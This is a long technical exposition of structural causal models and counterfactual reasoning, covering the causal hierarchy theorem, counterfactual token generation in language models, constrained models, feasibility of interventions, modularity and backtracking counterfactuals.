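Under Y = U, the drug does nothing. Under Y = X xor U, it cures half of the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, whether patients choose the drug themselves or an experimenter assigns it. Intervening on Y does not change X in either model. The models therefore have identical observational and interventional distributions, so no trial, however large, could distinguish them.

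Suppose a patient took the drug and recovered. If Y = U, abduction gives U = 1, and she would have recovered without the drug. If Y = X xor U, abduction gives U = 0, and she would not have. The probability that she needed the drug is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. To check which is right, someone would have to withhold the drug from the same patient on the same occasion, which is impossible once she has taken it.

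Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, describes such models with a *response variable*, which assigns each patient one of four types: she recovers only with the drug, only without it, in either case, or in neither. A trial measures the recovery rate p with the drug and the rate q without it, but these don't determine the shares of the four types. If p = q = 1/2, the share of patients who recover only with the drug can be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the probability that a treated patient who recovered needed the drug can be anything from 0 to 1. Other rates narrow this range. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, at least 0.8 of all patients must recover only with the drug, so the probability is at least 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

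*Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, a post on an online forum, encounters the same problem with mixtures of four functions and adds that someone could build a device to follow any of the mixtures. Such a device would use a particular type of function on each occasion, even if its inputs and outputs didn't reveal which one.

Experiments can answer some questions about what would have happened. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim give the example of a treatment's effect on the people who would naturally choose it, which an experiment can measure if it also records what each person was going to choose. They contrast this with the probability that a patient would recover with the drug but not without it, which no randomised experiment can sample. If X is whether the patient takes the drug, Y is whether they recover and U is a fair coin flip,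 this probability is 0 under Y = U and 1/2 under Y = X xor U, although both models give a recovery rate of 1/2 with or without the drug.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the drug example is typical. They divide what an SCM determines into three layers, corresponding to seeing, doing and imagining. Layer 1 contains the observational distribution, and layer 2 contains the distributions under each intervention. Layer 3 contains the joint distributions of outcomes under several interventions in the same context, such as the probability of Y₀ = 0 and Y₁ = 1 together.

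*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) formally states the theorem. A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one, relative to an SCM M, if every SCM that agrees with M on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher layer. The SCMs for which this happens form a set of measure zero, just as a line has zero area in a plane. Layer 3 doesn't collapse to layer 2 for either model of the drug, because the two models agree on layer 2 but disagree on layer 3.

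The theorem is about whole layers, and about data without further assumptions. A trial can still put bounds on a counterfactual, and a causal graph can still allow someone to calculate the effect of an intervention from records. A graph contains assumptions about interventions, because a missing arrow from X to Y means that setting X would not directly change Y. Bareinboim and colleagues infer from the theorem that conclusions about a layer require knowledge from that layer or a higher one. Yang and Bareinboim connect this rule with Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out".

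A type of model can have measure zero and still be common in practice. Engineers build deterministic machines, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* gives fully deterministic SCMs as an exception in which experiments do determine all counterfactuals. If treated patients always recover and untreated ones never do, every patient must be of the type that recovers only with the drug. Inferring layer 2 from layer 1 has no such exceptions, because observational data never determine all the effects of interventions. For example, if every patient takes the drug and recovers, the records don't show what would happen without it.

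Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem that uses topology instead of measure. They show that the SCMs for which layer 3 collapses to layer 2 form a *meager* set. A meager set is a countable union of sets, each so thin that every open region contains a smaller open region that avoids it. In their topology, the open sets correspond to hypotheses that statistical data could verify. A meager set in this space contains no non-empty open set, so no amount of data could verify that a collapse has occurred. Any assumption that lets researchers derive counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general must therefore be statistically unverifiable. The result holds even if researchers already know the time order of all the variables.

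This is a stronger obstacle than a failure of positivity, which an experiment could fix. But it applies only to verification using data on the model's variables. Someone might still be able to justify an assumption by taking the system apart or by having built it.

### What a language model would have written

Some counterfactuals about language models remain open even though people built the models. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step a neural network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler draws one at random. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) ask how a text would have continued if one of its tokens had been different. In their example, a model outputs that its favourite colour is blue, and adds that blue is the colour of the sea.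 If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues from there, the sampler makes new random choices, and the model may generate thanks to the user for asking. Chatzi and colleagues want a continuation that keeps the original random choices, such as a remark about lavender.

They represent the sampler as a structural function T = f(D, U), where D is the list of token probabilities and U is noise. Many combinations of a function and a noise distribution produce tokens with exactly the probabilities in D, but they give different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues choose the *Gumbel-max* model, which gives each token t its own noise value U_t and selects the token with the highest total:

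T = the token t with the largest log D_t + U_t

The noise values are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With this distribution, each token is chosen with probability exactly D_t. To generate a counterfactual text, one recalculates D for the altered text and reuses the same noise values.

A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose there are three tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the sampler has drawn C. A change earlier in the text would have made the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Compare Gumbel-max with a sampler that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments for A, B and C, in that order, and picks the segment in which a uniform random number falls:

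| Noise model | Would have been A | Would have been B | Would have been C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Segments, same random number | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| New draw | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under the segment rule, drawing C means that the random number was between 0.6 and 1. The new segment for B runs from 0.4 to 0.7, so a quarter of those numbers now lead to B. Under Gumbel-max, only A can overtake C, which it does with probability 0.25. B can't, because the change lowers B's and C's totals equally. All three rows come from samplers that produce the right token probabilities for every text, so no collection of outputs would show which row is correct.

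Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel-max because it has *counterfactual stability*, which means the sampler switches to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original one. The segment rule violates this when it switches from C to B. Stability is no longer guaranteed if the sampler first discards unlikely tokens, as many systems do. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same noise model but infers the noise from a finished text, while Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the token that the model originally produced.

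Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for running the model again when the prompt is different, which is the last row of the table. Real samplers use deterministic pseudo-random numbers, so the question of what the code would have done with the same numbers has a literal answer. Beckers thinks users regard this as an implementation detail, and points out that Gumbel-max doesn't reproduce that answer either unless someone first replaces the sampler. On the intended reading, each draw is random, and as in his other nondeterministic models, the original run adds only the fact that the original inputs led to the original tokens. Every later step's input includes the prompt, so if the prompt changes, none of those inputs recurs and the original run has no bearing on the new one.

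Whether to require stability therefore depends on the purpose. Stability helps reduce the number of samples needed to compare several language models. It hinders someone looking for a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer, because it favours answers close to the original.

### Is there a fact to find?

Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that causal inference doesn't need counterfactuals of this kind, and that Pearl's account of them rests on metaphysical assumptions without empirical support. A doctor using either Y = U or Y = X xor U would give the next patient the same advice, because in both models the recovery rate is 50% with or without the drug. The models differ only in how they pair a patient's outcome with the drug and her outcome without it, and nobody can observe both. Anyone who claims that a patient's type existed before she took the drug and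 settled both outcomes is assuming determinism.

Pearl answers that the probabilities in such a model reflect our ignorance. In a passage that Beckers quotes, Jin Tian and Pearl describe the exogenous variables as the missing details of a study, including each person's physiology, history and "mental and spiritual attitude". On this view, a patient's type summarises real facts about her, and the counterfactual has a definite answer. If the data don't reveal it, researchers can still look for bounds. Beckers notes that the dispute returned in 2023, when Pearl and Scott Mueller disagreed with Dawid and Stephen Senn over how to choose treatments for individual patients.

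Beckers proposed a compromise in December 2025. He accepts Pearl's view when the exogenous variables stand for real properties, but argues that such properties don't always exist. For example, a system might have three basic states a, b and c, which produce the outputs 1, 2 and 3. A coarser model has a variable Z that is 1 in state a and 0 otherwise. When Z = 0, the output can be 2 or 3. To make this model deterministic, we would need to add a variable W that decides between them. But in an SCM, W must also be able to vary when Z = 1, and state a has no finer details for W to describe. So a deterministic system can have a correct model that can't be made deterministic by adding variables that stand for real properties.

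The argument assumes that there is a most detailed level of description and that the model includes every combination of the exogenous variables' values. A modeller could avoid the conclusion by letting W have a value only when Z = 0, but would then have to exclude some combinations of Z and W. Beckers expects the reply that one should choose better variables, and responds that nobody has a criterion for choosing them that doesn't beg the question.

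For models without such hidden variables, Beckers treats the outcomes under different inputs as independent, so what happened with the drug carries no information about what would have happened without it. If a treated patient recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without the drug is 1 − q, which is 1/2 in the example. Beckers agrees with Pearl that a general account of counterfactuals is possible, and with Dawid that it shouldn't assume universal determinism or use variables that stand for nothing real. Dawid regards counterfactuals as meaningless where no such hidden variables exist, although he had suggested the same independence assumption. Sainyam Galhotra and Halpern reached equivalent results in 2024.

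Data don't support the independence assumption over its rivals, and Beckers doesn't claim that they do. He argues that if a model is *causally complete*, meaning that it leaves out no cause of its variables, any other choice adds a dependence with no basis in reality. He considers completeness realistic for systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. In medicine it is much harder to establish. If U in the equation Y = X xor U turned out to be a gene, the model without U would have been incomplete. With the gene included, the treated patient who recovered would certainly not have recovered without the drug, and the answer of 1/2 would be wrong. The trial results would be the same with or without such a gene.

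## When an assignment should be excluded

We justified the full product by assuming that an outside force could set any group of variables to any values at once. This is reasonable for lightning, matches and fires, but not for variables that are related by definition. A doctor might record a patient's low-density cholesterol (LDL), high-density cholesterol (HDL) and total cholesterol (TOT). If we leave out a third component, LDL + HDL = TOT. Beckers and colleagues point out that nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and TOT to 180, because 120 + 70 is 190. Yet a standard SCM with these three variables has a submodel for this intervention, and its solution is (120, 70, 180).

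### Causes and definitions

Writing TOT = LDL + HDL as a structural equation does not rule out impossible totals. The equation gives the right total as long as nobody intervenes on TOT, but do(TOT = 180) replaces it and leaves LDL at 120 and HDL at 70. Nothing anyone does to a patient could produce that assignment, because the parts add up to 190. An intervention can also override the forest fire equation, FF = max(L, MD), but the resulting assignment is possible. Firefighters who keep the forest from burning during a thunderstorm bring about L = 1 and FF = 0.

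The forest model can contain both causal equations and definitions. Let N be the number of sources of fire, so that N = L + MD by definition and N can be 0, 1 or 2. Adding N raises the number of assignments from 32 to 96. Only 32 of these satisfy the definition, one for each assignment of the original model, including all 28 that break a causal equation. So excluding assignments that violate a definition gives no reason to exclude one in which U_M = 1 but the match stays in the arsonist's pocket.

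Beckers and colleagues list other relations that work like definitions. Weight in pounds determines weight in kilograms, a point's Cartesian coordinates determine its polar coordinates, and the chemical composition of a liquid determines whether it is water or sulphuric acid.

The philosopher James Woodward proposed a test for such cases called *independent fixability*. A set of variables passes if separate interventions could combine any value of one variable with any values of the others. These combinations need only be compatible with logic, mathematics, definitions and relations between parts and wholes. L, MD and FF pass the test, even though nobody knows how to prevent lightning. The set fails if N is added, and the set of LDL, HDL and TOT also fails.

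Doctors have reasons to keep TOT, even though dropping a variable is the simplest response to a failure. LDL is difficult to measure directly, so they usually estimate it from total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides, another fat in the blood. Some datasets contain only the total. Beckers and colleagues therefore keep the redundant variables and exclude assignments instead. They describe their framework as a formal version of Woodward's informal suggestions.

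### Permitted assignments and disconnected equations

In a standard SCM, the set C of permitted assignments contains every combination of the variables' values. In a *causal model with constraints*, C can be smaller, and some endogenous variables may have no structural function. A solution must satisfy the equations and belong to C. A statement is true under an intervention if it holds in every solution of the resulting submodel.

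Suppose one researcher studies heatstroke using the temperature in Celsius, TC, and another uses Fahrenheit, TF. Their combined model has two causal equations and one constraint:

TC = U
HS = 1 if TC ≥ 40, and otherwise 0
Constraint: TF = 1.8 × TC + 32

HS is 1 if the patient suffers heatstroke. In the context U = 35, the results are:

| Operation | TC | TF | HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35 | 95 | 0 |
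| do(TC = 40) | 40 | 104 | 1 |
| do(TF = 104) | no solution | no solution | no solution |
| disconnect TC, then do(TF = 104) | 40 | 104 | 1 |

Under do(TF = 104), the equation TC = U still holds, so TC remains 35. But 35 degrees Celsius is 95 degrees Fahrenheit, so C contains no assignment with TC = 35 and TF = 104. Both "the patient would suffer heatstroke" and "the patient would not suffer heatstroke" are therefore vacuously true, as they were in the possible-worlds structures with missing worlds.

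*Disconnecting* TC removes the equation TC = U without putting a constant in its place. The constraint then determines TC, and the patient suffers heatstroke. If all ranges are finite, a statement holds after disconnecting a variable exactly when it holds after setting that variable to each of its values. Here the constraint rules out every value except 40, so only 40 affects the answer.

Celsius and Fahrenheit behave differently in the table only because the modeller attached the causal equation to TC. For cholesterol, the choice of what to disconnect has medical consequences. In the equations that Beckers and colleagues use, LDL increases the build-up of plaque in the arteries and HDL reduces it. Suppose a patient has LDL = 120 and HDL = 70, and someone lowers TOT from 190 to 170:

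| Disconnected | LDL | HDL | Plaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no solution | no solution | no solution |
| LDL | 100 | 70 | decreases |
| HDL | 120 | 50 | increases |
| both | any permitted pair that adds up to 170 | any permitted pair that adds up to 170 | not determined |

The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call an intervention like the last one *ambiguous*. "Lower the patient's total cholesterol" doesn't determine what happens to the arteries. With disconnection, whoever asks the question must choose a method or accept several solutions.

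Ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, the forest has two sources of fire. If we disconnect both L and MD and set N to 1, there are two solutions, one with only lightning and one with only a match. The forest burns in both, so it would still have burned with only one source.

In geometry, an intervention can be impossible by one method but possible by others. A point with X = 3 and Y = 4 is 5 units from the origin. To change X to 4, one can slide the point sideways to (4, 4), slide it directly away from the origin to about (4, 5.33), or rotate it around the origin to (4, 3). Each method disconnects a different pair of the other coordinates. Sliding the point either way can also change X to 6, but rotating it can't, because rotation keeps the point 5 units from the origin.

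### Constraints that apply only some of the time

Some relations are neither definitions nor equations for a particular variable. In a market, supply S usually equals demand D, but they can differ if a government fixes the price. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) represents such relations with *causal constraints*. Each constraint comes with a list of the sets of variables one can intervene on while it still applies. S = D applies when someone intervenes on supply, demand, both or neither, but not on the price. An ordinary structural equation for X applies unless someone intervenes on X, so these models include real-valued SCMs as a special case.

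A law of physics can apply under every intervention. For a fixed amount of an ideal gas at constant volume, pressure is proportional to absolute temperature, so doubling one doubles the other. An SCM must include this law twice, as the equation for pressure and as the equation for temperature. Intervening on both variables replaces both equations, so the SCM has a solution in which the temperature doubles and the pressure stays the same. Blom and colleagues' model has no solution for that intervention.

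Their method can also handle the two thermometer scales. If the modeller specifies that TC = U applies unless someone intervenes on TC or TF, do(TF = 104) gives TC = 40 without any disconnection. But whether an equation applies can depend only on which variables someone sets. Lowering total cholesterol through LDL and lowering it through HDL both set TOT, so the method can't distinguish them. Beckers and colleagues note that disconnection can, although their own constraints can't switch on and off. They regard the two frameworks as complementary.

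### Feedback without a unique solution

An intervention can also lack a solution when no definition is involved. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, give a five-variable example in which one intervention removes every solution and a second restores one. Three variables are enough to show how this happens:

X = Y + Z
Y = 1 − Z
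Z = X + 1

| Intervention | Solutions (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|
| none | (1, −1, 2) |
| do(Y = 1) | none |
| do(Y = 1, Z = 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| do(Y = −1) | (z − 1, −1, z) for every number z |

Without intervention, the first two equations give X = 1 and the others follow. Setting Y to 1 leaves X = 1 + Z and Z = X + 1, which together require X = X + 2, which has no solution. Setting Z as well breaks the loop and restores a solution. The last row sets Y to −1, the value it already had, yet this gives infinitely many solutions because it removes the only equation that singled one out.

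Excluding assignments wouldn't help with do(Y = 1), which already has too few solutions. This failure also differs from the one in the cholesterol example. If no variable is an input to its own function, feedback can cause problems only when an intervention leaves at least two variables governed by their equations. An intervention that sets every variable has exactly one solution, as the closure argument requires. In the cholesterol example, LDL = 120, HDL = 70 and TOT = 180 is impossible even though the intervention sets all three variables.

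Bongers and colleagues define *simple* SCMs to avoid the difficulties with feedback. In a simple SCM, the equations for any subset of the endogenous variables have a unique solution for given values of the others. Any intervention on a simple SCM produces another simple SCM, so modellers can include feedback within this class without checking each intervention separately.

Sometimes a model should have no solution. Blom and colleagues study a reaction in which an enzyme binds to a substance to form a complex, which then releases a product and the free enzyme. New substance flows in at a constant rate k₀, and the complex turns into product at a rate of k₂ times its concentration. If an experimenter holds the concentration of the complex at c, the difference between the concentrations of the substance and the free enzyme changes at the rate k₀ − k₂c. Unless c = k₀/k₂, this rate is not zero,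 so the reaction never reaches equilibrium and a model of its equilibrium should have no solution.

If nobody intervenes and the reaction settles, the final concentrations depend on how much free and bound enzyme there was at the start. Blom and colleagues prove that no SCM for the four concentrations can represent this dependence. Experiments that fix three concentrations determine the structural equation for the fourth, and these four equations don't include the starting amounts. The missing information is that free and bound enzyme add up to a constant. This sum stays constant unless someone intervenes on one of them, so it can be added as a causal constraint.

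### What someone could have done

An assignment can respect every definition and still be irrelevant to some questions, because nobody could have brought it about. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield) gives the example of an operator who can abort an automated process. The operator aborts (H = 1) if there is an alarm (A = 1) and enough time to respond (T = 1), and a bad outcome occurs if the operator doesn't abort. In the actual case, the alarm sounds but there is too little time. Under do(H = 1), the bad outcome doesn't occur.

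This counterfactual is correct about the machinery, because an abort would have prevented the outcome. It does not show that the operator should have aborted, because the intervention overrides the shortage of time. Chakraborty and colleagues call this mismatch the *intervention–feasibility gap*. The same gap can appear in advice to rejected loan applicants, when a change that would reverse the decision in the model is one the applicant cannot make.

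Their solution is to add a description of each agent's options to the SCM. The description specifies which variables the agent controls, what each action costs, and when each action is available, given what the agent can observe. An agent could have prevented an outcome only if some sequence of available and affordable actions would have prevented it. If every action is free and always available, the agent's options are the ordinary interventions on the variables the agent controls.

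One of their examples is a system that pauses only if enough people approve. Suppose an attack is under way and the threshold is three of five signers. The intervention do(paused = 1) prevents the loss, but no signer controls that variable directly, and one signer's approval isn't enough. Three signers together could have prevented the loss if the time for approvals hadn't run out. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sequence of actions that prevents the loss exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete, so a proposed sequence is easy to check, but no known fast method always finds one.

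In this framework, infeasible assignments stay in the SCM, and the restriction applies only to claims about what a particular agent could have done. This seems preferable to deleting them. A ranger near the arsonist might have been able to stop the match, but nobody could have stopped the lightning. An investigator can still use do(L = 0) to find out whether the match alone would have burned the forest.

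### Mechanisms that can't be broken separately

Interventions rely on the autonomy of structural equations, which philosophers often call *modularity*. When Nancy Cartwright raised a worry about economic policy, Pearl replied that the modeller should include the side effects. But for some equations, there may be no action that changes one without changing the others. In *Modularity*, Cartwright argues that modularity can fail and generally does, and that causation can exist without it.

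Imagine a factory that makes a useful substance in a reaction that also produces a pollutant. Let S be 1 if the factory starts the reaction, X be 1 if it produces the substance and Y be 1 if it produces the pollutant:

X = S
Y = S

The intervention do(Y = 0) with S = 1 gives X = 1, meaning that the substance is produced without the pollutant. This is logically consistent, but if both come from the same splitting of the same molecules, nobody can stop the production of one without stopping the other. The two equations then describe one mechanism, and the submodel gives a definite result for an experiment that nobody could perform.

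Hausman and Woodward (1999) defend the connection between causation and manipulation in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. Under the *causal Markov condition*, a variable is statistically independent of everything it doesn't affect once we know the values of its direct causes. They argue that this condition is implicit in the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, so anyone who rejects the condition must also reject that view.

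The rough idea is that once we hold X's direct causes fixed, any remaining variation in X must come from outside the modelled causes, much as it would in an intervention. If Y still varies with X, changing X seems to be a way to change Y, which suggests that X is a cause of Y. So if X does not affect Y, no correlation should remain.

The factory is a difficult case for this argument if the reaction is a matter of chance. If the reaction succeeds 80% of the time when the factory starts it, then X and Y each have a probability of 0.8 given S = 1. Independence would give them a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but they always occur together, so their joint probability is 0.8. Neither causes the other. A defender of the condition can say that the model leaves out a common cause, which is whether the molecules split. An opponent can answer that if the splitting is pure chance, "the molecules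 split" is just another description of the production of X and Y.

Cartwright replied in comments first published in 2002 and later reprinted as *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (Cartwright 2009), a title that states her position. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) accept that she had exposed gaps in their argument. They reconstruct its central part and cast doubt on her claim that the causal Markov condition typically fails, but leave many of her other criticisms unanswered. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) calls their proof invalid. She also objects that it starts from the wrong premise, because it assumes that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test, rather than that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

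A user of SCMs can accept that Hausman and Woodward's proof is disputed and still use interventions where separate mechanisms exist. Someone can hold back the arsonist's arm without affecting the lightning, whether or not modularity is part of what causation means. The factory's equations aren't backed by separate mechanisms like these, and neither a general definition of causation nor the form of the equations can supply them.

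### What better variables can cure

Choosing different variables solves some of these problems. The factory's model could replace X and Y with one variable for the reaction, which would remove the misleading query about producing one without the other. If the manager wants to know whether a filter would help, the model could instead use separate variables for the pollutant produced and the pollutant released, because a filter in the pipe can stop the release without changing the reaction.

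Leaving out a variable can also help. Blom and colleagues show that if the modeller treats the complex in the enzyme reaction as hidden and nobody intervenes on it, an SCM can represent the equilibrium of the other three concentrations. This SCM can't answer questions about holding the complex at a chosen level. A doctor who drops TOT from a model avoids impossible totals, but loses a way to use records that contain only TOT.

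Other failures can occur however finely the modeller divides the system. When a researcher disables a gene, a cell may respond by increasing the activity of another gene with a similar function, so the intervention also changes how other parts of the system behave. A modeller who knows about the backup gene can include it, but no one could tell from the original list of variables that it was missing.

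Which variables are correct also depends on the question. McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* identifies three widely accepted rules: the values of one variable must exclude each other, they must cover all the alternatives, and different variables must represent distinct things. McDonald argues that whether a model satisfies these rules depends on which possibilities one considers.

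For example, suppose a pigeon called Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. "If the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true if the chip has to come from this factory, because then a red chip must be scarlet. If the chip could be any colour, making it red is an ambiguous intervention, like lowering total cholesterol, because Alice would peck at a scarlet chip but ignore a crimson one.

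In another example, which McDonald takes from Pearl, two lamps share a switch. One is on when the switch is up, the other when it is down. A single piece of wire can close only one circuit at a time, so with the existing wiring the lamps can't both be on. McDonald concludes that they must be two values of one variable. With a second piece of wire they could both be on, so they need separate variables. Someone who wants to predict the effect of flipping the switch should exclude the assignment with both lamps on, but an electrician planning to rewire the room needs it.

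## Changing the past instead of breaking an equation

In an acyclic SCM, the context and the equations together determine everything that happens, so supposing that something else happened requires changing one or the other. An intervention changes an equation, while a *backtracking* counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the context, so the different event has different causes.

Take the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, and suppose there had been no fire:

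| | U_L | U_M | L | MD | FF | Broken equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Intervention, do(FF = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | FF = max(L, MD) |
| Backtracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The intervention leads to an impossible assignment, in which lightning strikes, a match falls and nothing burns. Backtracking leads to the only context without a fire, where there is no lightning and no match falls. So lightning would still have struck under the intervention but not under backtracking.

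The supposition doesn't always determine the context. Without a match, the context could be U_L = 1, U_M = 0, where the forest burns, or U_L = 0, U_M = 0, where it doesn't. Backtracking therefore needs a way to compare altered contexts.

### A distribution over altered contexts

The first general semantics for backtracking in SCMs comes from von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. They add one item to the model, a *backtracking conditional* P_B(u* | u), which gives the probability of each altered context u* if the actual context is u. Multiplying it by P(u) gives a probability for every pair of contexts. The calculation again has three steps:

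| Step | Pearl's method | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update the probability of each context on the evidence | Keep the pairs in which u fits the evidence and u* makes the supposition true, and rescale their probabilities |
| 2 | Replace an equation | Add up the pairs that share the same u* |
| 3 | Solve the submodel in the actual contexts | Solve the original model in the altered contexts |

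Suppose the actual context is U_L = 1, U_M = 1, and each exogenous variable independently keeps its value with probability 0.9. If no match is dropped, U_M must have changed to 0. The context with lightning then has weight 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the context without lightning has weight 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the forest burns with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. The intervention do(MD = 0) instead gives probability 1, because it leaves U_L at 1.

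This choice of P_B has three properties that von Kügelgen and colleagues consider natural: the actual context is the most probable altered context, going from u to u* is as probable as going from u* to u, and each exogenous variable changes independently of the others. But many other choices also have these properties. At the opposite extreme, one can ignore what happened and set P_B(u* | u) = P(u*). Supposing "had there been no match" then gives the same answer as observing that there was no match, which is 0.17 for the arsonist who prefers thunderstorms.

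The first step has a surprising effect when the evidence leaves the context open. Return to the observer who knows only that the forest burned, with independent probabilities of 0.1 for lightning and 0.2 for a match. Supposing that there had been no match changes the probabilities of the *actual* contexts:

| Actual U_L, U_M | Given the fire | Given the fire and the supposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.286 | 0.783 |
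| 0, 1 | 0.643 | 0.196 |
| 1, 1 | 0.071 | 0.022 |

A context without a match is easier to reach from another context without a match, so supposing that no match fell counts as evidence that none did. The probability that the forest would have burned is then 0.74, compared with 0.36 under Pearl's method. As we make changes to the exogenous variables less likely, the answer approaches 1, as if we had discarded every fire the arsonist started. This seems wrong, since imagining that no match fell is not evidence about whether one did. If we instead update on the fire first and then choose an altered context separately for each actual one, the probability is 0.39. The problem disappears when the evidence determines the context.

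### When backtracking and intervening agree

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a model with three numerical variables to show how the answer depends on what changes:

X = U_X
Y = X + U_Y
Z = X + Y + U_Z

Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, which implies U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. What if Y had been 3?

| Method | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| do(Y = 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Backtrack by changing only U_Y | 1 | 3 |
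| Backtrack by changing only U_X | 2 | 4 |
| Backtrack by changing both equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Backtracking gives the same result as intervening if it changes only the variable's own exogenous input. The match has such an input, U_M, but the fire has none, so backtracking from "no fire" has to change the lightning and the match.

A modeller can represent an intervention as a change of context. In an appendix, von Kügelgen and colleagues add an exogenous variable R for each endogenous variable. When R is "off", the usual equation applies, and otherwise the variable takes the value of R. For the fire, R = 0 sets FF to 0 even when L = 1 and MD = 1, without breaking any equation in the enlarged model. This removes the impossible assignment, but the modeller still has to supply the same information about overridden mechanisms, now as part of the equation.

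Without such an addition, some suppositions have no solution. In the forest model, no context has lightning without fire, so we can't use backtracking to work out what would have happened if lightning had struck without starting a fire. Philosophers call these suppositions *counterlegals*, because they contradict the laws. Tyrus Fisher has proposed backtracking where possible and otherwise using as few interventions as necessary.

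Backtracking counterfactuals also don't reveal the direction of causation. Two models with the same solution in every context have the same backtracking counterfactuals, whatever P_B is. In the beacon example, U → X → Y and U → Y → X both imply that if X had been dark, Y would have been dark too, because there would have been no fleet. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians' counterfactuals also backtrack, and that they can't distinguish a chain of causes from a common cause.

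Backtracking has the advantage of requiring only the solutions, not the full structural functions, but someone still has to choose P_B. The method is best suited to diagnosis. If a bank's algorithm rejects a loan application, an applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know the effects of an intervention, including how a higher income would affect savings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for an applicant who wants to understand or contest the decision, and who can ask how someone the bank would have accepted would differ from them.

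### Which reading people use

Psychologists have found that people use both readings. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, Tobias Gerstenberg, Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado found in 2013 that participants were more likely to backtrack when a question explicitly concerned the causes of a counterfactual event, and that most did not backtrack when it concerned the effects. So people should backtrack more when asked "if the forest had not burned, would there have been a storm?" than when asked "if the forest had not burned, would the village have been safe?"

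Lance Rips and Brian Edwards found that people use the wording, the context and how deterministic a mechanism is to infer how the supposed event would most likely have come about. On this account, someone who hears "if Bob had not fired" first decides whether his rifle jammed or the captain gave no signal, then works out what would have happened to the prisoner. Jung-Ho Han and colleagues suggested in 2014 that people prefer backtracking exactly when it makes the counterfactual true. If so, people's agreement with a sentence is weak evidence of its usual meaning, because they may have chosen the reading that makes it true.

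Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp built a mathematical model of this flexibility in 2015. Each exogenous variable keeps its actual value with probability s, the *stability*, and otherwise takes a new value from its original distribution:

P_B(u* | u) = s · 1[u* = u] + (1 − s) · P(u*)

The context is again U_L = 1, U_M = 1, and the prior probability of lightning is 0.1. If no match had fallen, the probability of lightning, and so of a fire, would be s + (1 − s) × 0.1. This is 0.1 for s = 0 and 0.55 for s = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as s approaches 1. At s = 1, U_M can't change either, so only an intervention can prevent the match from falling. Von Kügelgen and colleagues find the formula too restrictive, because each variable either keeps its value or is redrawn independently of it. A slightly weaker storm, for example, gets no extra probability for being closer to the original storm than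 a clear sky is.

These findings don't show that one reading is best for every purpose. The philosopher James Woodward thinks the two kinds of counterfactual have different truth conditions, and that backtracking is suited to diagnosis and interventions to questions about what causes what.

### Small miracles

In his 1979 account, Lewis chose to let the laws of nature be broken. The closest world in which someone acts differently matches the actual past until shortly before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws, a "miracle", leads smoothly to the act. Afterwards the laws hold again. Like an intervention, the miracle changes a mechanism locally and leaves the background unchanged. Pearl objected that the miracles were "elusive" and replaced them with changes to equations.

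Breaking a structural equation usually doesn't require breaking a law of nature. For example, a policeman could grab the arsonist's arm. A miracle is necessary only if the model already includes everything that could have made a difference.

Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* illustrates the case against backtracking with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. You stand on a tall building with no safety net. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no wish to die, so if you jumped, there would be a net. Both statements can be true, because I hold the missing net fixed and you hold your wish to live fixed. But your statement doesn't describe what jumping would cause. In a deterministic world, keeping the laws would mean tracing every different choice back to different initial conditions of the universe, which nobody can causally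 influence.

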